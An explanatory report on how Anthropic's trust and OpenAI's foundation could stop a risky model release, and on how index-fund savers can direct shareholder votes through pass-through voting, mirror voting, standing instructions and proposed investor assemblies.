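### A profitable model that the guardians want withheld

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI have each trained a model that could earn $10 billion in its first year but would also make it much easier to break into hospital networks. Managers at both companies think their safeguards are good enough, but the trustees at Anthropic and the safety committee at OpenAI disagree.

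| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it can appoint and remove | Four of seven | All |
| Financial stake in the company | None | 26% of the shares |
| Way to stop a release | Through the directors it chose | Direct order from its safety committee |
| Who can sue if it neglects its purpose | The company and certain large shareholders | Its own directors and the attorney general |

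Anthropic's trustees would first have to hear about the model in time. According to loops, the charter before the listing required the company to notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, though an ordinary release to customers may not count. They could then give advice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that the trust can block major decisions, under terms that were undisclosed at the time. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, cites a passage in the prospectus that denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are consistent if the trustees can block a decision only through the board.

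So the trustees would turn to the four directors they had chosen, who could outvote the other three if they all voted to withhold the model. But these directors don't take orders from the trust. They must decide for themselves how to strike the balance the statute requires, and the law protects them if they decide in good faith to release the model. The trustees could then remove them and appoint others, but that takes time, and a company can release a model in an afternoon. Even then, the founders and employees might overrule the trust.

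A vacancy can also remove the majority held by the trustees' directors. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in October, according to loops. That left three directors on each side, and under the charter of the time, ties were broken by the chief executive, who in this example wants to release the model. Vas Narasimhan, another of the four, had joined only in April, so all four seats seem to have been filled for just a few weeks of 2026 before the autumn.

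The clearest real test so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development even if its rivals did not. Kahn describes the trustees as advisers on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks, so they had good reason to take a view. They may have supported the change, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, or they may have objected and lost. The trust has no duty to make public filings, as loops points out, so outsiders can't treat its silence as approval or as proof that it did nothing. The trustees probably lacked a board majority at the time, because Narasimhan had not yet arrived. Mowshowitz finds the same policy in the October prospectus, where Anthropic treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

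At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The safety committee can then order a halt without replacing any directors or showing that the company broke its own rules. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

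The committee's weakness is that it belongs to a foundation many of whose directors also sit on the company's board. Aprill thinks it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". If OpenAI were worth $800 billion and halting the model's release cut its value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $21 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good causes. Even a conscientious director could find that a strong argument for releasing the model. Anthropic's trustees would not face this temptation, but they would have to act through other people.

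Both sets of guardians would also depend on the company for most of what they knew about the model. A trustee who works a few days a month can't test whether the model helps an attacker get into a hospital, and she may have to rely on an evaluation that the company's own AI systems ran and summarised. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangement is partly a gamble on the trustees' character. The arrangement depends at least as much on whether the trustees get accurate information.

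### Who pushes a company towards profit?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies tend to shed their social commitments. Suppose the insurer's shares trade at $10 because it pays claims fairly, and a bidder who plans to refuse more claims offers $12. A saver with 100 shares may dislike the plan. But with a hundred million shares outstanding, her refusal won't stop the takeover, so she may as well take the extra $200. If everyone reasons like this, the bidder wins, although most shareholders would have preferred a fair insurer. Boards know this and may cut claim payouts themselves to keep the share price high enough to deter bidders.

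The usual remedies, such as founder shares and boards modelled on those of charitable foundations, take power away from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic used these remedies against the wrong people. When they designed their structures, both companies had "superstakeholders" rather than scattered shareholders. The chapter uses this term for employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company can't do without. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares, but unhappy researchers can leave together, and a supplier of computing power can stop the work entirely. Altman once said that OpenAI would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

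OpenAI's crisis fits this account well, because employees who wanted Altman back were also protecting the value of their shares. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy those shares, and some considered writing the company's value down to zero. A share sale that closed a few months later let employees sell some of their stock and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

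Still, the chapter relies heavily on one episode and describes its reading as speculative. Employees might have revolted because they trusted Altman, or because the board barely explained itself. A workforce with that much power could also use it to stop a reckless release. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which should weaken their profit motive, though perhaps not their staff's. The argument is strongest as a warning that employees and suppliers can have leverage over trustees. Anyone who designs a trust should ask what the company would lose if these groups refused to accept the trustees' decision.

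AI may change whether a trust or foundation can hold a company to its purpose. If AI systems take over most of the company's research, trustees may find it easier to dismiss a popular chief executive, but they will also have fewer employees to warn them about a dangerous release. Suppliers of computing power should gain leverage, because the AI systems would run on their machines.

In Lévesque's view, Anthropic and OpenAI end up behaving much like Google because the cost of training and running AI systems forces all three to satisfy investors. Google is an ordinary company, though its DeepMind unit professes nearly the same mission as the other two. Anthropic had raised over $30 billion by September 2025, $13 billion of it in one round. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.2 billion in revenue and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

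These figures are stronger evidence of financial pressure than of the trust's failure to resist it. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, so it could disappoint investors for some time before it ran short of cash. Its commitments to suppliers may constrain it more, because it would still have to pay for data centers if its board withheld its best model. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, more than twelve times those nine months' revenue.

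In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the same research, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further but also to give outsiders new tools. Anthropic's founders can outvote every public shareholder, and a hostile bidder can't buy their Class F share on the market, so the takeover threat in Hart and Zingales's theory hardly applies while they stay. Securities law is probably more useful, because a listed company must disclose a good deal about its business and investors can sue if it misleads them. An investor who learned that Anthropic had ignored its trustees while advertising their independence might have a case, though she would be suing over the effect on her shares.

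Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, draws a harsher lesson from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024), he argues that even well-meaning founders struggle to commit a company to an enforceable purpose, and that governments could make a fatal mistake by relying on them to do so. The terms that California and Delaware later imposed on OpenAI support his argument, because the most direct power to stop a release in either company came from a settlement that public officials negotiated.

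### Companies that foundations have owned for generations

Foundations controlled large companies long before AI companies existed, especially in Denmark. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still controls Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk but has about three-quarters of the votes. Foundation-controlled companies are rare in the United States, partly because a 1969 tax law limits how much of a business a private foundation may own.

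*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research that finds foundation-owned companies relatively profitable. The Danish economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues, who have studied these companies for many years, found that they also borrow less than other companies, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Some of this may be because the companies were already doing well when their founders gave them away, since a founder with a failing business has nothing to endow a foundation with.

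The research is less clear about how close a foundation should be to its company. Some distance seems to keep the foundation's directors from adopting the managers' priorities. Foundations also do better when their directors feel like owners. Anthropic's trustees probably won't feel that way, according to the chapter, because they serve one-year terms and some have left early, with only Shah remaining of the original five.

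Foundations can use their power over a company. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the company's board about how fast the board should change. The chair and six other independent directors stepped down, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company. Unlike OpenAI's directors two years earlier, the foundation did not face employees threatening to leave or a supplier that could halt the company's operations to force a reversal.

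But the foundation acted because it thought the board had been too slow to respond to competition in the American market for weight-loss drugs, and it wanted the company to sell more. Danish foundations typically aim to keep a company independent and healthy and to spend its dividends on science, art or other good causes, so a profitable product usually serves both aims. Asking a company to hold back its best product is quite different, and the success of foundation-owned breweries and drugmakers over the past century provides little evidence that the company would do it.

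The other large difference is the need for capital. A foundation that controls a company through ordinary shares loses voting power whenever the company sells new stock that the foundation can't afford to buy, so many foundation-owned companies have grown slowly out of their own profits. Special voting shares let Anthropic issue as much stock as it likes without reducing the trustees' power over the board, but they don't reduce what the company owes. A brewery that grew out of its own profits could hold back a new beer and lose a year's sales, but if Anthropic held back a model, it would have to pay the rent on $417 billion of leases with revenue from the models it was still willing to sell.

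## Can savers direct the votes cast with their money?

Few companies have a trust or foundation that appoints directors. At most companies, ordinary shareholders elect the board, and much of the stock belongs to people saving for retirement. They often invest through an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list and charges low fees. The fund's manager usually decides how to vote those shares, but pass-through voting lets savers direct the votes on the shares held for them.

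### Where a saver's wishes drop out

Suppose the woman with the flooded kitchen has $50,000 in index funds that are worth $4 trillion in total and own 9% of her insurer. If the insurer has a billion shares, her part of the funds' stake is about one share.

If she had bought that share herself, she would receive a ballot before each annual meeting and could vote on the directors, the executives' pay and any proposals from other shareholders. But the fund owns the share, so the fund gets the ballot. The fund's board normally leaves voting to the firm that manages the money, which American law calls its investment adviser. A small team at that firm applies one written policy to thousands of companies. It often uses research from a proxy adviser, a firm that advises investors on how to vote at company meetings. The insurer then counts her share along with the funds' other shares, about 90 million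 of them.

Nobody has asked the saver what she wants. The firm has a fiduciary duty to vote in the fund's best interest, which managers generally take to mean the long-term value of its investments. She might gladly accept a slightly smaller pension if it meant the insurer paid valid claims, but the voting team doesn't know that, and other savers in the fund may disagree.

*Mass Corporate Governance* (Griffin, 2026) cites an estimate that institutional investors control about 71% of the votes in publicly traded shares. According to *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026), a dozen or so professionals at the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, vote in America's biggest companies on behalf of millions of people. In 2025, Vanguard voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies (Society for Corporate Governance, *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship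 Report*, 2026).

### A menu of voting policies

BlackRock introduced pass-through voting for large clients in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street followed in 2023. Savers in these programs usually pick one voting policy from a menu rather than voting on each company separately, and the manager applies that policy to their proportionate share of the fund at every meeting. If savers with 10% of a fund pick a policy of voting against a particular director, the manager votes 10% of the fund's shares in that company against her and votes the rest according to the other savers' policies and its own.

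Vanguard offered savers five voting policies in 2026. Savers could follow each company's board, follow the fund's own policy, or copy the votes of other shareholders. The other two policies came from proxy advisers. Egan-Jones's policy focused on investors' wealth, while Glass Lewis's gave weight to environmental, social and governance (ESG) concerns. The table shows how savers who made a choice divided their money (Vanguard, 2026).

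| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Use the fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | Not offered | Not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Copy other shareholders | Not offered | Not offered | 1% | 1% |
| Do not vote | 2% | 2% | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

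People who hoped that savers would push companies to behave better will find these figures discouraging. The ESG policy led in 2023, when the program was a small pilot, but by 2026 three times as much money was voted as company boards recommended as was voted under the ESG policy. The percentages are weighted by dollars, so wealthier savers count for more. Among people with accounts at Vanguard, 38% of those under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80, who tend to have far more saved. Hu and colleagues also cite *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li, Lund and colleagues, 2025), which found that savers who joined Vanguard's pilot leaned towards management.

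In 2026, the number of savers who had chosen a policy in Vanguard's program rose from 82,000 to 507,000, and the money behind those choices rose from $9 billion to $151 billion. Most of the growth in dollars came from adding funds to the program. In its 2025 report, Vanguard counted $264 billion of eligible assets in the eight participating funds, and savers' choices covered about 3.4% of that money. By July 2026, about $4 trillion was eligible, and savers' choices covered 3.8%.

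Participation looks slightly better when measured by the number of people. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that the new funds would double the number of eligible investors to roughly 20 million, so participation among them rose from under 1% to about 2.5%. Joining also became easier. Vanguard said that in March 2026 ProxyVote.com, a voting website that tens of millions of people already used for shares they owned directly, began accepting choices from fund savers at any brokerage.

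Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors, usually employers, also take part, and their plans cover more than a million people. When an employer picks the voting policy, its workers have no more say than when the fund manager picked it.

BlackRock's program looks much larger. At the end of June 2026, BlackRock managed $8.79 trillion in index funds and accounts that hold shares. Of this, $3.96 trillion was eligible for voting choice, and clients were using it for $923 billion, or 23% of the eligible money. But most of these clients are institutions such as pension funds, which have staff to read a voting policy. Among the individual savers BlackRock invited, Hu and colleagues put enrolment at less than 5% of accounts.

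The most recent detailed figures from State Street Global Advisors are from early 2025, when its program covered about $1.9 trillion. More than 25,000 holders of its American funds had joined, along with more than 60 institutions that owned about 12% of the eligible institutional assets.

Individuals say they want more influence than they use. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes a survey of 914 investors that Ipsos conducted for Vanguard in mid-2026. In it, 85% said it was important that managers consider their preferences, and 55% had a strong interest in programs like this one. Part of the gap probably exists because some investors don't know about the programs. It is also rational to skip a choice that controls one share in a billion.

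### What the choices add up to at one company

The funds in the example own 9% of the insurer. If savers choose how to vote 3.8% of the funds' money, and those savers are spread evenly across the funds, their choices determine about 0.34% of the insurer's votes, or 3.4 million shares out of a billion. The ESG policy, with 12% of those choices, determines about 0.04%. A single investor with a moderately large stake could easily outvote all of these savers combined.

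Greater participation would have a limited effect. If every saver in these funds took part and chose policies in the same proportions as participants did in 2026, the ESG policy would control about 1.1% of the insurer's votes and the board-aligned policy about 3.4%. At a company like Anthropic, where the founders hold more votes than all public investors combined, savers could not win a vote on general shareholder matters even if they all agreed.

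Savers are also limited to the voting policies on offer. BlackRock offers sixteen from three proxy advisers, including a Catholic policy, a climate policy and one for union pension funds, but none is specifically about AI. A saver who worries about AI-run claims departments has to pick a general policy and hope that the firm behind it shares her view. AI tools might eventually remove this limit, though not the others, by voting on each proposal as the saver would.

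Pass-through voting has advantages over most ways of holding a company to account. Like any shareholder vote, it doesn't weaken when a company replaces its staff. It also costs savers almost nothing, and institutions already use it for large sums. A pension fund could now apply its own voting policy on AI through BlackRock without moving any money. But votes are proportional to the money invested, so a saver with $5 million has a hundred times the influence of one with $50,000, and customers without savings have none.

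### When choice helps savers and when it hurts them

Savers who vote for themselves may know less than the manager they replace. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2025) models this trade-off mathematically. In the basic model, a fund owns a company and the fund's investors vote on a proposal. The proposal has a common value, such as its effect on profit, which is uncertain but the same for everyone. It also has a private value, which differs between investors and can reflect moral or political views. The manager receives some information about the common value, and investors may have their own.

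They compare three systems: the manager casts all the votes, all investors vote directly, or each investor chooses whether to vote or delegate. If investors all want the same thing and information is free, letting them choose works best. Investors who know something useful vote, and the others delegate to the manager instead of guessing, as they would if everyone had to vote.

Disagreement changes this result. Suppose shareholders must decide whether a person should review every claim that the insurer's AI agents reject. The review is equally likely to attract customers and earn each saver $100, or to only add costs and lose each saver $100. The manager's research is right three times out of four. If the manager follows it, each saver gains $25 on average.

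One saver also cares about fair treatment and values the review itself at $60. Suppose her vote would decide the result. If she delegates, the proposal passes half the time, and her average gain is $55. If she always votes yes, the profits and losses cancel out on average, and she gains $60. She therefore casts her own vote, which leaves her $5 better off than delegating would, but leaves each saver who cares only about money $25 worse off. Malenko and Malenko call this the information effect. It leads investors to delegate less than would be best for them as a group.

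A second effect works in the opposite direction. One investor's vote matters only if the result is close, and it is close only when most people who vote directly oppose the manager's block of votes. Otherwise the manager's side would win easily. An investor who delegates when the vote is close therefore tips the result against the majority of direct voters. If enough investors hold extreme views, people can delegate too much, and making everyone vote may even be better.

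Growing disagreement among savers is the usual reason for offering them a choice in how their money is voted, but whether that choice is good for them depends on whose views grow stronger. If nearly everyone becomes more opinionated, too few people delegate and the manager's information is wasted. If only people who already had strong views become more extreme, moderates keep delegating and choice works well.

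A manager with fewer votes to cast also has less reason to pay for research, which gives savers another reason not to delegate. In one version of the model, this cycle continues until nobody delegates and the manager learns nothing, even though all the savers want the same thing. In another, a manager offers clients a choice over voting mainly to stop unhappy ones from withdrawing their money, although investors as a group would do better without that choice.

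These dangers seem remote at Vanguard, where savers direct less than 4% of the eligible money. BlackRock's clients direct enough to make the problem worth watching, but most of them are well-informed institutions or follow a proxy adviser that does its own research. The model treats following a proxy adviser's policy as voting for oneself, so it may overstate how much information a vote loses. It also measures only the welfare of investors. If a saver votes for human review because she worries about customers who own no shares, her vote might lower investors' returns and still do more good than harm.

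### Should index funds vote at all?

Malenko and Malenko begin with a manager who has useful information and acts in investors' interests. Law professor Dorothy Lund doubts that index fund managers have much reason to become informed. In *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (2018), she argued that these funds promise to match an index at the lowest possible cost, and that a manager that studies a company pays for the research while rival funds holding the same shares benefit equally. Suppose a manager holds $10 billion of the insurer's stock and good research raises its value by 1%. The manager's savers gain $100 million, but at a fee of 0.03% the manager earns only $30,000 more a year. Lund proposed that lawmakers consider restricting such funds from voting, leaving decisions to investors with a reason to study the company.

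If index funds stop voting, everyone who still votes gains influence, including founders, hedge funds and the index funds' opponents in a dispute. A less drastic proposal is mirror voting, in which a fund casts its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. If 60% of the other shareholders' votes favor a proposal, the fund casts 60% of its own in favor and 40% against. Jonathan Macey, another law professor, supports mirror voting in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), which calls the rise of index funds an existential threat to American markets.

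Hu and colleagues tested several of these proposals by recalculating the results of about 645,000 ballot items at 9,451 companies between 2005 and 2025 as if index funds had followed a different rule. In their June 2026 draft, mirror voting changed only 12 results, while having index funds not vote at all changed 1,996. All 12 changes came on contentious items where a proxy adviser disagreed with management, and ten favored management, according to their summary, *Mirror Voting*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

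The figure of 12 is uncertain. In the abstract of a later version, Hu and colleagues say mirror voting would have changed fewer than half a percent of outcomes, and perhaps far fewer, depending on the method. Half a percent of 645,000 is more than 3,200. That is still a small share of all votes, but most ballot items are routine and nobody expects them to be close, so it offers little reassurance to someone who cares about one contested merger.

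Critics also worry that a mirroring fund could greatly magnify a few votes. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Mirroring the Market* (2026) gives the example of a company with 50 shares held by active investors and 50 by an index fund. If the only active investor to vote on a resolution holds one share and votes in favor, the fund votes all 50 of its shares in favor too, and the resolution has the support of 51 of the company's 100 shares. Hu and colleagues find little sign of this in past votes, where mirroring changed results no more often at meetings with low turnout than at others.

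But *House of Mirrors* (Lund and Talley, 2026) emphasizes that investors might behave differently once they knew that index funds would copy their votes. If index funds own a quarter of a company, mirroring makes each remaining shareholder's vote worth a third more. A hedge fund with 6% of the shares would have the influence of one with 8%, and a founder with 30% would have the influence of one with 40%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out any change in investors' behavior.

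The larger problem for savers is that mirror voting transfers their influence to investors who are, on average, richer or more closely connected to the company, rather than reflecting savers' own wishes. The INDEX Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would require the largest fund managers to follow instructions from savers who gave them and mirror the market when voting everyone else's shares. At current rates of participation, nearly all of the votes would be mirrored.

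### The SEC lets managers stop voting

On December 1, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, told managers that they could adopt any of these arrangements. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that a manager and an index fund can agree that the manager will not vote at all, will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections. Almazora explains that the guidance also covers mirror voting and pass-through voting. The SEC has not ordered anyone to change, but its chairman, Paul Atkins, said it was "time to break with the status quo".

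The option to abstain helps company meetings reach a quorum, because shares voted "abstain" count towards it. A quorum is the minimum proportion of shares that must be represented before a meeting can decide anything. The SEC cites a September version of the paper by Hu and colleagues, which estimates that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds did not take part. Their June draft had put the figure at 10%. However, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against when a proposal needs the support of a majority of the shares present.

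Any of these arrangements requires full disclosure and the client's informed consent. When the client is a mutual fund, the SEC treats the fund itself, not its investors, as the client and lets the fund's board decide how much voting authority to give the manager. The woman with $50,000 in an index fund could therefore learn from a document that her fund no longer votes on the insurer's directors, without anyone having asked her. Under the same guidance, the board could instead choose pass-through voting, which would give her a say. Cost may influence the board's choice, since a fund that doesn't vote needs no voting team.

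### Standing instructions to follow the board

While fund managers experiment with giving savers a choice, companies have begun to collect votes from people who own shares directly. Individual shareholders vote about 30% of their shares, compared with about 77% for institutions, according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026). Individuals who do vote tend to support management, so boards have good reason to want more of them to vote.

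A standing voting instruction is an order, given once, that decides a shareholder's votes at later meetings. The law professor Jill Fisch proposed the idea in 2017 to help individuals take part, and her version would have let them choose whom to follow. Exxon Mobil's version, which the SEC's staff cleared in September 2025, lets them follow only the board. Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) explains that shareholders can apply the instruction to every matter or exclude contested board elections and major transactions. Joining is free. Proskauer's *Corp Fin Allows Auto Voting for Retail Shareholders* adds that members can leave at any time or override the instruction on any proposal, and that they receive a reminder every year.

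The SEC's staff cleared similar programs at Goldman Sachs and Tesla in late September 2026, and said that any company could copy Tesla's. At Goldman, about a third of the votes cast had recently gone against $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, and about a quarter of the shares had not been voted. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, reports that Tesla's clearance came before a delayed annual meeting and a possible vote on merging with SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies.

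These programs could easily matter more than savers' choices. Individuals own about 30% of Goldman. If they vote 30% of those shares, the unvoted rest amount to 21% of the company. If holders of a tenth of these unvoted shares joined, the board would gain about 2.1% of all votes, six times the influence of Vanguard-style choices in the insurer example. Hu and colleagues calculate that 1,439 past results would have changed if individuals' shares had followed management by default. A voluntary program would change fewer, and companies made little use of such programs in the 2026 season.

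James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, called the design "blatantly one-sided" and argued that people should be able to set voting instructions on issues such as climate or executive pay. The SEC's staff replied in October that companies need not offer an instruction to vote against the board, but that a program could let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations under some conditions. Under the present design, shareholders who want to oppose the board must still vote separately at each meeting.

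There is a reasonable case for these programs. A shareholder who trusts the board gives up little by joining and can change her mind, and not voting wouldn't represent her views any better. A public benefit corporation could also use such votes to resist investors who wanted it to drop its purpose. But the instruction still applies when the directors change. If new directors decided that the insurer's AI agents should reject more claims, shareholders who had joined would keep voting for those directors until they noticed and opted out.

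### How shareholders have voted on AI

Shareholders can raise the subject of AI by putting a proposal on the company's ballot. Most of these proposals ask for a report, for example on how the company uses AI or what data it trains on, and boards can usually ignore them even if they pass. The votes still give directors a public measure of discontent. In 2024, requests for reports on the use of AI won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix. That was high support for a new subject, given that both boards had recommended voting against the proposals.

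The largest funds have since given little support to similar requests. Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in 2025, a category that normally includes requests about AI's effects on workers, privacy or human rights. That result covers only shares voted under Vanguard's own policy, so savers who had chosen the ESG policy could still have supported some of the proposals.

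State Street Investment Management says in its *Stewardship report 2025* that it doesn't support shareholder proposals on topics that the company receiving the proposal hasn't judged material to its business. This rule is particularly awkward for proposals on AI. If an insurer hasn't declared that errors by its AI claims agents are material, State Street won't support a proposal asking for a report on those errors, even though shareholders may need the report to find out whether they are material.

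Savers can also express a view by choosing a different fund. Morningstar's *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review* found that American sustainable funds supported environmental and social proposals far more often than American fund managers overall, and that European managers opposed company boards more often than American ones did. Switching directs all of a saver's votes at once, but she may pay higher fees, and her workplace pension may not offer a suitable fund.

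By 2026, the number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote had fallen by 47%, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). Average support for all shareholder proposals rose from 24.3% to 27.9%, and support for requests to disclose political spending reached a record 42%. These figures do not separate AI proposals from the rest, but the support for disclosing political spending suggests that investors will back a request for information when they see a clear connection with the company's risks. Average support may also have risen because weaker proposals disappeared, so the increase isn't good evidence that investors became more sympathetic.

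Shareholders may soon find it harder to make proposals. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals on their ballots. Under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's own rules would decide which proposals go to a vote. Some states are already more favorable to boards. Texas, for example, lets companies restrict who may submit proposals, and Exxon's shareholders approved moving the company's legal home there in 2026, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026). If the SEC abolishes the federal rule, a saver could choose a voting policy that supports proposals for reports on AI, but her fund's companies might never put one to a vote.

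## Would citizens' panels or AI delegates give savers a better voice?

Few savers use the voting choices that fund managers offer them, and for most people that is sensible. An index fund that holds 500 companies receives at least 500 ballots a year. A saver who spent fifteen minutes on each would need 125 hours, about three working weeks, and her stake would almost never change a result. Economists call this rational apathy. Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) argue in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* that it is worse in company votes than in national elections, because many citizens feel a duty to help choose a government but hardly anyone feels a duty to vote on an insurer's directors.

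Two proposals are based on the premise that most savers will never do this work. One would choose a small group of savers by lot and pay them to study the issues for everyone else. The other would give each saver an AI delegate that learns her views and votes accordingly.

### Who studies the ballots today

Two proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the voting research business, which regulators helped to create. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces this to 1988, when the US Department of Labor told pension managers that voting their shares was part of their fiduciary duty. The SEC adopted a similar rule for investment advisers in 2003, and over time nearly all of them decided to vote on everything. Buying recommendations was cheaper than studying thousands of companies. SEC letters, since withdrawn, also suggested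 that managers could avoid conflicts of interest by handing their votes to a proxy adviser.

Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, complains that proxy advisers can influence companies without buying any shares. Hart and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest: research has found that whether a company buys consulting from an adviser affects the adviser's recommendations about it. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to investigate the advisers, and the SEC's chairman said in December 2026 that managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use one, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). But managers that stop buying advice still don't know what their savers want.

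### Returns or welfare?

A manager might reply that it doesn't need to ask savers, because it can vote for whatever makes them richest. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defense of this view. If a company maximizes its profit, shareholders can give their gains to whatever causes they like, and nobody has to support a cause they dislike.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales answer that this works only when making money and doing good are separate activities. Suppose the insurer saves $2,000 by wrongly refusing to dry out the woman's kitchen, and the mold that follows does $10,000 of damage. Shareholders who care about her could send her the $2,000, but they would need another $8,000 to repair damage that paying the claim would have prevented. ECGI's *The investor as citizen in a changing capitalist order* gives antibiotic resistance as a real example, since preventing it costs less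 than curing it. Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should maximize shareholders' welfare, including their concerns besides money, rather than market value alone.

They also expect small investors to vote quite generously. If a fairer claims policy cost the insurer $100 million, a saver who owned a billionth of the company would lose ten cents, so even mild concern for customers could decide her vote. But similar policies at 500 companies would cost her far more, which weakens the argument, and savers close to retirement might not want to pay. A body that sets policy for a whole fund at once would at least have to consider the total cost.

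Managers can't avoid value judgments by looking only at returns, either. BlackRock and Vanguard owed savers much the same duty, but between 2021 and 2023 BlackRock supported 73% of resolutions on civil rights and racial equity at large American companies, while Vanguard opposed all of them.

A 1974 law requires American retirement plans to use their assets only to provide benefits, and the Supreme Court said in 2014 that this means financial benefits. Some lawyers conclude that a plan may not give up returns for other aims, while others reply that the case concerned the duty of prudence, not the duty of loyalty. A fund that set up a savers' panel might have to settle that argument in court.

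### An assembly of savers chosen by lot

Hart and colleagues model their proposal on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a political question and recommend an answer. Ireland used them before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. An investor assembly would have 150 members and serve a large index fund for one year.

Savers would receive lottery tickets in proportion to the money they had invested, and the organisers would adjust the draw so that the panel's members resembled the fund's investors. Each member would have one vote, regardless of how much they had invested. Large investors who wanted to cast their own votes could opt out beforehand. Initially, savers could also withdraw their votes after seeing a result they disliked.

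Before meeting, members would receive a packet about the past year's ballots and earlier assemblies' decisions. They would spend the first weekend in small groups, choosing at least two topics. A committee of members would pick the experts and reading material, and everyone would study for a month. At the end of a second weekend, members would vote on guidelines. For example, they might tell the fund to support human review of claims that AI systems reject, provided the review costs less than a stated share of profit.

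A guideline would need 60% support, because a random group can differ from the population it comes from. If 49% of savers favored a policy, an assembly of 150 would still pass it by simple majority more than a third of the time. With the 60% rule, that would happen less than once in 200 assemblies. But the rule would also strongly favor the status quo, since a policy that 55% of savers wanted would fail roughly nine times out of ten.

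The guidelines would be only advisory at first, though the fund would have to give detailed reasons for overruling them. Companies can also ignore most shareholder proposals. Hart and colleagues think the assembly would still have influence, because a large fund can vote against directors who ignore it. After State Street and the other two big managers pressed companies with few women on their boards, 495 American companies added at least one woman.

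The assembly's great advantage is that it represents even savers who do nothing. In the earlier example, savers' choices among voting policies controlled about 0.34% of the insurer's votes. If the same funds followed an assembly's guidelines, the assembly would influence nearly all of the 9% of votes they hold. Hart and colleagues put the assembly's cost at $1.1 million a year, which for a $1.2 trillion fund is less than five cents a year for a saver with $50,000.

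That saver would have about a 1 in 160,000 chance of being drawn each year, so she would almost certainly never serve. Her influence would depend on whether enough people like her served. As with pass-through voting, richer savers would have more influence.

### A pension fund that obeyed its members

Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, which invests the pensions of Dutch shop workers, has twice promised to follow a vote of its members. Members can't move their savings to another fund, so a vote is worth more to them than to savers who can leave.

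In June 2018 the fund invited 24,776 members to vote on whether it should add responsible consumption and production to the three United Nations goals it already raised with companies. The invitation explained that financial returns would not be the only consideration, and the board guaranteed that it would implement the majority's choice. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2021), in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, report that 1,669 people voted, a turnout of 6.7%. Of these, 67.9% were in favor, 10.8% were against and the rest had no opinion. The researchers described the fourth goal to half the voters as an addition and to the other half as already planned, but the framing made no real difference. Among the roughly 200 voters who expected the fourth goal to lower returns, 58% still supported it.

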